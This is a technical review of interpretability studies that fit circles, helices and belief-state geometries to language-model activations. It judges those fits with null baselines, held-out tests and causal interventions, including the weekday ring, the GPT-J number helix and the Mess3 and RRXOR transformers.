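Gupta and colleagues ran several tests on the space between the days. The first relies on earlier findings that activations from ordinary text lie in regions where small changes have little effect on later layers, with more sensitive regions between them. If the days form a continuous ring, sensitivity should be about equally low all the way round, whereas seven separate states should produce seven minima in sensitivity.

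They drew the same kind of spline, but at layer 2, and changed the activation at the weekday's own token in sentences that don't ask for a day. To move a prompt about day s to position u on the curve, they replaced its activation a with

$$x = a+\sigma(u)-c_s$$

where σ(u) is the point on the spline and c_s is the average for day s. They then measured how the activation at the end of the sentence changed at layer 28.

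Equal steps along the ring had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 was 3.7 times as sensitive to a step along the ring between days as at the days. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. On a grid of points inside and outside the ring, the insensitive regions extended from each day like spokes. The contrast was much smaller when changes in every direction counted equally, with ratios of 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 respectively, so GPT-2 XL had almost no spokes by that measure.

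The minima might arise only because the vocabulary has a separate token for each weekday. To check this, Gupta and colleagues recalculated the output distribution without the weekday tokens. The pattern weakened, but seven peaks in sensitivity remained between the days.

The steps also appeared on the question prompts from the earlier steering study when the change was made to the weekday token at layer 2. When it was made at the answer position in layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a mixture of two days' activations turns almost directly into a mixture of their probabilities. Smooth steering there is therefore weak evidence about how earlier layers represent the day.

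### Looking for something between the days

Points between two weekdays would most naturally represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and measured the angle of each activation in the weekday plane. As in the original study, early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle represented clock time, 24 hours would span that gap and the shifts would reach 22° to 30° in each direction. Phrases about weather or mood, such as "very rainy", produced shifts about as large as those for time.

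Of the variation among the hour averages, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane. Almost any plane would leave out most of that variation, so a steering experiment gives better evidence. It used 84 prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. The researchers compared three changes of equal length:

| Change to the activation at the weekday token | Effect on the predicted hour |
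|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction perpendicular to the ring | less than 0.03 hours |
| Along the "late minus early" difference, with its component along the ring removed | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

The last row is a positive control. It shows that the prompts and measurement can detect a change in represented time, so the null result for the ring isn't due to an insensitive test.

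Uncertainty between two days was another candidate for producing activations between them on the ring. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty instead moved activations inwards along one day's spoke. At an even split, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt fully committed to one day. Individual activations formed two clusters, one on each spoke, though the clusters overlapped for adjacent days. An average over both clusters would have fallen between the days, where few activations lie. Researchers who fit shapes to concept averages should therefore plot the individual activations too.

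The final test checked whether ordinary text fills the arcs, as the wide scatter described earlier might suggest. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week, replaced the final day with each of the seven in turn, and subtracted the mean of each excerpt's seven activations. This reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text shifting all seven days together.

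The circular arrangement, the calendar order and smooth steering near the output all hold up under these tests, but the claim that the arcs represent intermediate values loses support. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that a different interpolation between the averages might give different results. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature.

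### Circles that come from word statistics

A circle doesn't need to serve any calculation in order to exist. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived it from how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

$$M_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where P_ij is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. In Wikipedia, this association between two months depends mainly on the number of months between them. The table for the twelve months is then circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, as in the argument about cyclic similarity in the previous section. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of the full table, so they place the months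 in a circle. These models have no later layers that could do calendar arithmetic.

The theory also predicts how much variance a plain circle should explain. Suppose each extra month of separation multiplies the association by ρ, counting both ways round the year and every further lap. The variance on the k-th harmonic is then proportional to

$$\lambda_k\propto\frac{1}{1-2\rho\cos(2\pi k/12)+\rho^2}$$

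This gives the first-harmonic sine and cosine a combined share between 18% (ρ near 0) and 63% (ρ near 1). With this pattern of association, text statistics are enough to explain a circle with an R² of 0.6 for the months.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from the table and learned 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. (They left out "May" because of its other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so they carry enough information to order the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

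Static word embeddings are therefore a useful null baseline. A circle can fit better in a language model than it does with shuffled labels or in untrained networks because the model has learned which words occur together. But the theory doesn't cover everything that happens in later layers. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

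### Three interventions and their controls

The three basic ways of changing an activation in the running network need different controls.

| Change | Question | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with its fitted value | Does the shape keep what later layers need? | The whole activation from another prompt; the average activation; another shape with the same number of basis functions |
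| Remove the fitted directions | Does the network depend on them? | Random subspaces of equal rank that remove as much variance; unrelated tasks |
| Move along the curve | Do intermediate positions have intermediate effects? | A straight path; a random change of equal length; a direction known to affect the output |

Engels and colleagues used the first kind on questions such as "Two days from Monday is":

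1. Find the plane of the circle with the five-component probe described earlier.
2. Move the activation's position in that plane to the point for a different starting day.
3. Set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so that other information about the original day can't determine the answer.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits of the original answer and the new one.

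In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this intervention worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying the five principal components. In another test, on a grid of points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

They repeated the test with the sparse autoencoder's plane, which they had found without weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this plane had a slightly smaller effect than the trained probe's plane. When they applied both planes unchanged at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane shifted the logit difference by 2.3 towards the new answer, while the probe's plane had almost no effect because the probe had fitted details specific to layer 8.

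This intervention shows that later layers can read the starting day from the plane, but it doesn't show that they use the circular order. If the seven averages were equidistant and the network picked the nearest one, writing a point from a fitted circle would still select the right day. To test the order, a researcher can repeat the experiment with circles fitted to shuffled orders of the days. If later layers use the calendar order, the calendar circle should have a larger effect than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

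If the fitted curve passes exactly through the averages for all seven days, replacing activations with the curve's values for those days is the same as replacing them with the averages. A stricter test would fit the circle without Wednesday, replace activations with the circle's prediction for Wednesday, and check whether the network's answers change as they should.

The second intervention removes the fitted directions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the fitted plane, and x̄ is the average activation, the new activation is

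$$x'=x-QQ^\top(x-\bar x)$$

A drop in accuracy shows that the network needed something in the plane, though any large disturbance might cause the same drop. The usual control is to remove random planes of equal rank, but this changes the activations too little unless the researcher matches the size of the change. If the weekday plane holds 25% of the variance, removing it changes a typical activation by half its distance from the average. Removing a random plane in 4,096 dimensions changes it by only about 2% of that distance. Planes sampled in proportion to the variance, as for the earlier null baselines, are a fairer control if they hold about as much variance as the weekday plane.

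The hour-prediction test is a good example of the third kind because it had a random control of equal size and a positive control.

### How a subspace swap can mislead

In subspace patching, a researcher takes the part of one prompt's activation that lies in a chosen subspace and copies it into another prompt's activation, leaving the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which the patch changes the output through a subspace that the network doesn't normally use for the concept.

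Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for working days and −1 for weekends, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real prompt, although later layers would respond if it changed. Working days then have activation (1, 0) and weekends have (−1, 0), and neither coordinate explains how the network tells them apart.

If we now swap only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying it from a working day to a weekend changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate moves from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Copying it from a weekend to a working day gives (0, −1) and shifts the output the opposite way. The results look like successful control of the day type, even though swapping either coordinate alone would not change the output.

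Swapping parts of the subspace separately can expose this illusion. So can comparing the altered activation with real ones, since no real prompt in this example has a second coordinate of 1. The risk is greatest when researchers train the subspace to change the output, because the training can find dormant directions like this one. The illusion also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension.

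### Addition instead of rotation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What day is three days after Wednesday?" A network with a weekday circle might instead rotate three-sevenths of the way around it. Llama answered 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly when the offset was no longer than one cycle.

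The researchers trained subspaces so that swapping their contents between prompts would change the starting day, the offset or the answer. At the last token, the starting day and offset were easy to swap up to layer 18. After that layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately), those swaps largely failed and swaps of the answer began to work. The circle was present at the weekday's own token throughout, but probes didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

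Swaps between tasks showed that the model had calculated the sum in month questions, not just the resulting month. Copying the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. Across such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, which couldn't happen if the model tracked only the position on a twelve-month circle.

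Probes trained on addition found sines and cosines with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and changing these changed the answers to calendar questions. However, the researchers had to make the written pattern ten times larger, so these features may not control the answer alone. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to these directions. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer left it at 86%.

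Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces separately for each task, so the illusion above can't easily explain why swaps between tasks worked. Their result is also compatible with the earlier interventions on the circle. Rotation and addition both use the starting day, so writing a new one into the circle would change the answer either way. However, the studies used different models, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim that other models use the same method.

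### One curve with two functions

A model may use different parts of a shape for different purposes. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) showed this in a small network that reads numbers from 1 to 1,000 and reports the largest so far. Its single attention layer has to find the largest number, and its output table then has to identify it.

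The trained network placed the numbers along a curve. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance and increased almost steadily with the number. Write each number's vector as aᵢp + rᵢ, where p is this direction and rᵢ is everything perpendicular to it. When the current number is q, the attention score of the largest number m exceeds that of a smaller number k by an amount proportional to

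$$a_q(a_m-a_k)+r_q\cdot(r_m-r_k)$$

The first term depends only on order. If its magnitude is larger than the second term's, the rest of the curve can't change which number is selected.

The researchers then swapped each part separately. Suppose the sequence contains 300 and they give that token the order component of 700. When 500 arrives, the network should continue to output 300, because attention treats the token as larger than 500. If they instead swap everything except the order component, the network should output 700 until 500 arrives, then switch to 500.

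| Part copied from the larger number | Effect on order | Effect on identity |
|---|---|---|
| First component only | 40% of positions | under 1% |
| Everything else | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | almost all | almost all |

Swaps along the second component or random directions had neither effect, but those swaps were smaller, so they don't fully control for size. The incomplete 40% occurred mainly because the network doesn't separate nearby numbers sharply.

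In an example from Hindupur and colleagues, a probe predicted the number from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.22 with the direction that controls comparison. A very accurate probe can therefore give a poor direction for intervention, though they don't show how common this mismatch is in large language models.

### Results that pass descriptive tests

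*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a result passes a test of fit or similarity but fails an intervention test. The first experiment tested for a linear map from the activations of one Pythia model to those of another. A map passed if either its held-out R² or the linear CKA between the two sets of activations exceeded 0.5.

Randomly rotating the map's output reduced the median R² from 0.82 to about −0.96. Median CKA stayed at 0.61 because CKA compares the two sets of activations and doesn't involve the map. The other four nulls were maps fitted to shuffled pairs, random targets, disjoint text and an untrained network. Each of the five nulls was tested on four pairs of models, and 12 of the 20 cases passed the descriptive test.

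The intervention test changed an activation in the first model, carried the change through the map to the second, and compared the effects on their outputs. All 20 nulls failed this test, and the real map passed it in all four pairs.

The 12 failures aren't independent, since four of the nulls share a single CKA value within each pair of models. Held-out R² did better than CKA, with a median below 0.2 for four of the five kinds of null. The map fitted to disjoint text was the exception, with a median R² of 0.65 even though its effects on the two models' outputs were unrelated. In-sample R² accepted 80% of the nulls with eight stimuli and 20% with 8,192.

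A second experiment labelled each sparse-autoencoder feature by the token that occurred unusually often where the feature was active. This descriptive criterion rejected all 16 artificial features used as nulls. The researchers then removed each real feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of its token became worse than predictions elsewhere. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

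The label is therefore informative, but more than half of the labelled features failed the intervention. Some of those failures may be due to the intervention itself. In the smaller Pythia model, it detected 90% of the positive controls, which were directions chosen because they should affect the token. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is hard to interpret. A second intervention, which activated features where they are normally inactive, supported the label for 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two interventions.

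## Judging two published fits step by step

Eight questions cover most of what can go wrong with a reported fit:

1. How many independent points are there, counting concept values rather than prompts?
2. How many independent basis functions does the encoding fit use, or how many activation dimensions does the probe use?
3. What R² would the same fit have by chance?
4. What did the researchers choose after seeing the data, such as a layer, period or plane?
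5. What did they hold out, and did it include every example of a concept value?
6. Which properties of the real data does the null baseline keep?
7. How well does a rival shape with as many basis functions do?
8. Does changing the activation along the shape change the output as predicted?

A study of numbers in language models does well on most of these. A study of belief states in small transformers does well on one of its two data sources but leaves the chance level uncertain for the other.

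### The helix: points, rank and periods

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* used 10,000 addition problems, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to GPT-J's activation at the first number. This activation can't depend on the second number, which comes later in the prompt, so the 10,000 problems give only 100 different activations per layer, and therefore 100 independent points. Reducing the activations to 100 principal components discarded nothing, because 100 points span at most 99 dimensions around their mean.

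Only eight of the full helix's nine basis functions are independent, which gives the chance level of about 8% calculated earlier, so the number of coefficients is not a serious worry. The researchers also judged the helix mainly by its effect inside the network, not by R².

They chose the periods after looking at the data. They applied a Fourier transform to the layer-0 activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They report as a limitation that the period-2 peak appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361. The transform itself explains much of this, because with N numbers it measures only the periods N/1, N/2, N/3 and so on. For 360 numbers, one of these periods is exactly 2, but for 361 the nearest is 2.006. With 361 numbers, a signal that alternates between even and odd numbers spreads over neighbouring frequencies, and its peak falls to about 64% of its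 height. The later tests, which found that period 2 affects the output, are better evidence for including that period than the spectrum is.

Period 100 has weaker support. It is not on the list of periods for 360 numbers, where the nearest are 90 and 120. The activations also jump between 99 and 100, and a jump adds power at long periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about low frequencies and chose 100 partly because our number system is decimal. As shown earlier, a straight line plus a circle of period 100 also fits random walks well. These two components would therefore fit almost any smooth sequence, which leaves periods 2, 5 and 10 as the distinctive part of the claim.

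### Held-out numbers and shuffled order

To test for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted its predictions for the other 20% into the running network. Numbers are the right unit to hold out. The helix did better than nine principal components, even though those components came from the held-out number's own activation and the helix prediction used only the number's value.

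If the split was random, though, about 96% of the held-out numbers had a neighbour in the training set, so the split tests interpolation between known numbers.

In another control, they fitted the helix to the numbers in random order, and the fit had no relevant effect on the output. This shows that the helix can't fit just any arrangement. But a fit to shuffled numbers explains only about 8% of the variance, so it could hardly have had such an effect.

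The third test left out all numbers ending in 3. The researchers fitted a helix with only period 100 to the rest, then projected the activations for 3, 13, ..., 93 into its space. The points landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example. The researchers took this as evidence of a continuous curve. However, 92 and 94 were both in the training set, and any smooth sequence would put 93 near them. The helix also didn't include periods 2, 5 and 10, for which a missing last digit would have been a much harder test.

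### What patching adds

The strongest evidence comes from patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and ran GPT-J on the new version. They replaced the activation at that number with the fitted value for the original number, then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts. The table shows the average at the best layer for each fit.

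| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add b to a | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtract 23 from a | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Divide a by 5, rounding down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| Multiply a by 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
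| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 73% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. Nine principal components always explain at least as much variance as the helix, so the helix's advantage can't come from a higher R² and must come from keeping more of what later layers use. The polynomial also has nine basis functions and can follow any gradual trend, so its low score rules out smoothness as the explanation for the helix's result.

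The principal components beat the helix on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x. On division, the polynomial does as well as the helix. The researchers conclude that number activations may contain structure that the helix misses. The table has no error bars, so the small difference on the last task may be noise.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit a periodic account of the last digit. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high, so these answers still had the right last digit.

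However, a network could also get the last digit right by storing ten unrelated vectors, one for each last digit, and looking up the answer, without arranging the digits in circles. Periods 2, 5 and 10 provide five independent functions of the last digit, and the averages for ten digits span at most nine dimensions. The fit would therefore explain 5/9 of the variance among the digit averages by chance, whatever order the digits were in. None of the controls tests this alternative, because shuffling all 100 numbers breaks up the groups that share a last digit as well as changing their order.

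The proposed method of addition has less support than the helix itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, as if turning the hands of a clock. Activations at the last token fit a helix in a + b well, but the researchers could not isolate the step that creates it. The fit at the last token was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

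The paper also shows how little a high R² can guarantee. To show why a model might need circles, the researchers fitted a line to 50 principal components of the 100 number activations, with an R² of 0.997. They then added numbers along that line, and fewer than 20% of the sums with answers up to 100 were right. If the fit was a probe that predicts the number from the 50 components, as its use suggests, the R² expected by chance was 50/99, or 0.51. Because the numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 29, an R² of 0.997 also leaves a typical error of 1.6, which is too large for exact addition.

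### Periodic signals without usable digits

A later paper, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), showed that peaks in the spectrum are poor evidence of learned structure. It examined embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in many kinds of model, including older word embeddings, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

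The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the last digit. They scored them with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. All the sources in this table have the peaks:

| Source of the embeddings | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network | 78 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | near 0 |
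| Frequency counts alone | near 0 |
| Transformer, number sequences swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, every number redrawn at random by frequency | near 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. Fu and colleagues proved why this can happen. The power at a period and its harmonics measures how far apart the averages for the different remainders are, such as the ten averages for the last digits. For a probe to work, the scatter within each group must also be small in the directions that separate the groups. Otherwise the groups overlap, however strong the peak is.

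The probe test does well on several of the eight questions. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, and similarity between neighbouring numbers doesn't help the probes, because neighbours have different last digits. As a control task, the same probes were tested on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, and they stayed near chance.

The spectrum in the helix study was therefore a reasonable way to pick candidate periods, but it isn't evidence that GPT-J uses them. The patching results don't have this weakness. Fu and colleagues also found that learning addition doesn't always produce decimal periods. When they trained Transformers only on sums in which every number was a single token, the periods varied with the optimiser and the random seed. The periods in ordinary language models may therefore come from how people write and use numbers.

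In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums for every period up to 150 and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This makes the original choice of periods look less arbitrary. It is still weak support for period 100, because a probe for a slow wave can succeed on any activations that vary smoothly. The longer periods also had little causal effect on calendar questions, where the sums are small. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of ribbons and tori doesn't establish the shape either, because they treated problems as independent evidence.

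### Belief states in a triangle

In the second study, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must track to predict text well. They trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is the belief state.

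Suppose a process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who sees a single 1 thinks it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so the observer knows the next token will be 0.

In general, if η is the current belief as a row vector, the belief after token x is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

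Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Its beliefs are points in a triangle, and the set of all possible beliefs forms a fractal. Shai and colleagues took the 64-dimensional activations a from the transformer's last layer and fitted an affine map to the beliefs b:

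$$b\approx Wa+c$$

This is a decoding fit with 65 coefficients per predicted probability. The transformer read up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there were 88,572 possible contexts. If these counted as independent, the chance level would be below 0.1%. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. If the beliefs were spread evenly over the triangle, that error would correspond to an R² above 0.99.

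For the held-out test, they fitted the map on only 20% of the input–activation pairs and tested it on the other 80%. The error was about the same. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

The shuffle test kept the fractal but reassigned its points to inputs at random. The map fitted to the shuffled data sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. This is expected at chance level, because a fit that explains almost nothing predicts the mean. The test shows that a linear map can't produce a fractal from unrelated data. But any activations that record the recent tokens would also do better than the shuffled fit, since beliefs depend on those tokens.

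Saved checkpoints are a better control for this. The fractal was missing early in training and became more exact as the transformer's predictions improved. The input was the same throughout, so the architecture and the tokens alone can't explain the final fractal.

### A simpler rival in the middle of the network

One natural rival to a belief state is a weighted count of recent tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found such a count in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, adds up a separate contribution from each one. It can't easily apply the belief formula step by step. The researchers derived the best belief that separate contributions allow. For Mess3 it follows the rule

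$$r_d-\pi=\zeta\,(r_{d-1}-\pi)+v_{z_d}$$

where r_d is the approximate belief after d tokens, π is the belief before any token, v is a fixed vector for the newest token, and ζ = 1 − 3x, with x the chance of moving to each of the other hidden states. Every new token shrinks the old sum and adds one of three vectors. This rule also produces a fractal, but a different one from the true beliefs.

The activations after attention matched this second fractal for a middle range of Mess3 settings, and the final activations matched the true one. The researchers used PCA, sometimes slightly rotated, instead of a map fitted to the beliefs. PCA doesn't use the beliefs, so the expected picture is much less likely to be an artifact of the method.

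The rule also predicted that a single attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. In that range ζ is negative, so the contributions must alternate in sign, which one head can't produce because its attention weights are never negative. As predicted, transformers with one head performed worse in this range and captured the geometry incompletely, while those with two heads matched the theory.

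This makes the Mess3 result much stronger. A weighted count could produce a fractal in a triangle, but Piotrowski and colleagues distinguished the two patterns and found each at the expected stage. They did not fully explain how the last step turns one into the other, and they studied only Mess3.

### The process with 36 belief states

Shai and colleagues used a second process, RRXOR, to test whether transformers keep information they don't need to predict the next token. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

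No single layer contained the beliefs in linear form. The researchers therefore concatenated the activations of all four layers into one vector of 256 numbers, and the fit succeeded. In an online comment, Shai wrote that RRXOR results "look crisper when concatenating". Some of that improvement would happen by chance, because the fit to the concatenated activations has four times as many predictors.

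| | Mess3 | RRXOR |
|---|---|---|
| Possible belief states | infinitely many | 36 |
| Possible contexts of one to ten tokens | 88,572 | 1,046 |
| Activation dimensions in the fit | 64 | 256 |
| Chance level if contexts are independent | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Reported held-out test | 80% of pairs | none |
| Reported shuffle | 1,000 shuffles | none |

The chance level of 0.24 for RRXOR is a minimum. If all contexts with the same belief had the same activation, there would be only 36 distinct points, and 256 dimensions could fit any arrangement of them exactly. The activations for one belief must vary at least slightly, because otherwise the 64 dimensions of a single layer would also be enough, and single layers fail. The appropriate chance level is therefore between 0.24 and 1, depending on how much these activations vary between contexts.

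The paper's main evidence for RRXOR is a comparison of distances. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the fitted map. These distances matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers concluded that the transformer represents more than the next token.

The comparison favours beliefs because the researchers fitted the map to them. If the map fitted perfectly, its distances would equal the true belief distances. The first R² would then be 1, and the second would depend only on how beliefs relate to next-token predictions in the process itself, whatever the transformer had learned. The 630 pairs also come from only 36 states, so they are far from independent.

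The paper describes cross-validation and shuffling only for Mess3. For RRXOR, it reports no test that held out all contexts of a belief state or shuffled beliefs between whole groups of contexts. The 0.95 therefore shows that the joined layers distinguish the contexts well enough to reproduce the beliefs, but a record of the input spread across four layers might also distinguish them that well.

The result could still be correct. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to solve RRXOR perfectly, that did not represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a network to represent them linearly, so finding that a trained network does would be informative. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only whether the transformer represents the beliefs, not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

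### Later tests of belief states

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language by planting a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, in otherwise natural text. The researchers fitted a ridge regression from activations to the beliefs of an ideal observer on 4,000 documents, and it recovered the beliefs when scored on 1,000 others.

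Their controls separate recognising the current state from tracking how the states follow one another, which the RRXOR test does not do. A control model had a low R² for the beliefs but still identified the current state better than chance. After enough tokens from one state, a model can recognise that state from the text alone, without any knowledge of the ring. Identifying the state is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks these transitions.

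*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about discrete states. States found in the activations must predict held-out transitions, and intervening on a state must have effects specific to that state. The benchmark also compares the activations of a trained transformer with those of an untrained one.

### What each paper would need to add

The helix study needs a test of whether the order of the digits matters. The researchers could leave out every number with a given last digit, fit the full helix to the rest, and patch in its predictions for the missing numbers. Unlike a lookup table, a circle gives a prediction for a digit left out of the fit. With six coefficients for ten digits, the periodic part would have to explain more than 80% of the variance among the digit averages before its held-out predictions beat the mean.

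A matching null baseline would relabel the last digits at random, for example by swapping 3 and 7 in every number, and leave the tens digits alone. This keeps the digits and destroys only their order. There are 181,440 distinct circular orders, so the number of permutations wouldn't limit the test. If the real order had a much larger patching effect than nearly all the others, the network would depend on the circles and not only on the digits.

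The belief-state study needs to treat the 36 RRXOR belief states as its units. It should first leave out all contexts of one state, fit the map to the other 35 with a ridge penalty chosen using only those 35, and predict the missing state's position, repeating this for each state. It should then compare single layers with the joined layers on the held-out error.

They could also shuffle whole belief states only among those with the same next-token prediction. Every shuffle would then preserve the next-token information, so a better held-out score for the real assignment would directly support the claim that the transformer represents more than that information.

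The study also lacks an intervention. The researchers could change an activation from one belief state to another that has the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead. The model's prediction at that position should stay the same, and its predictions after further tokens should change to match the process. They would have to make the change in an early layer, because an activation in the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position.
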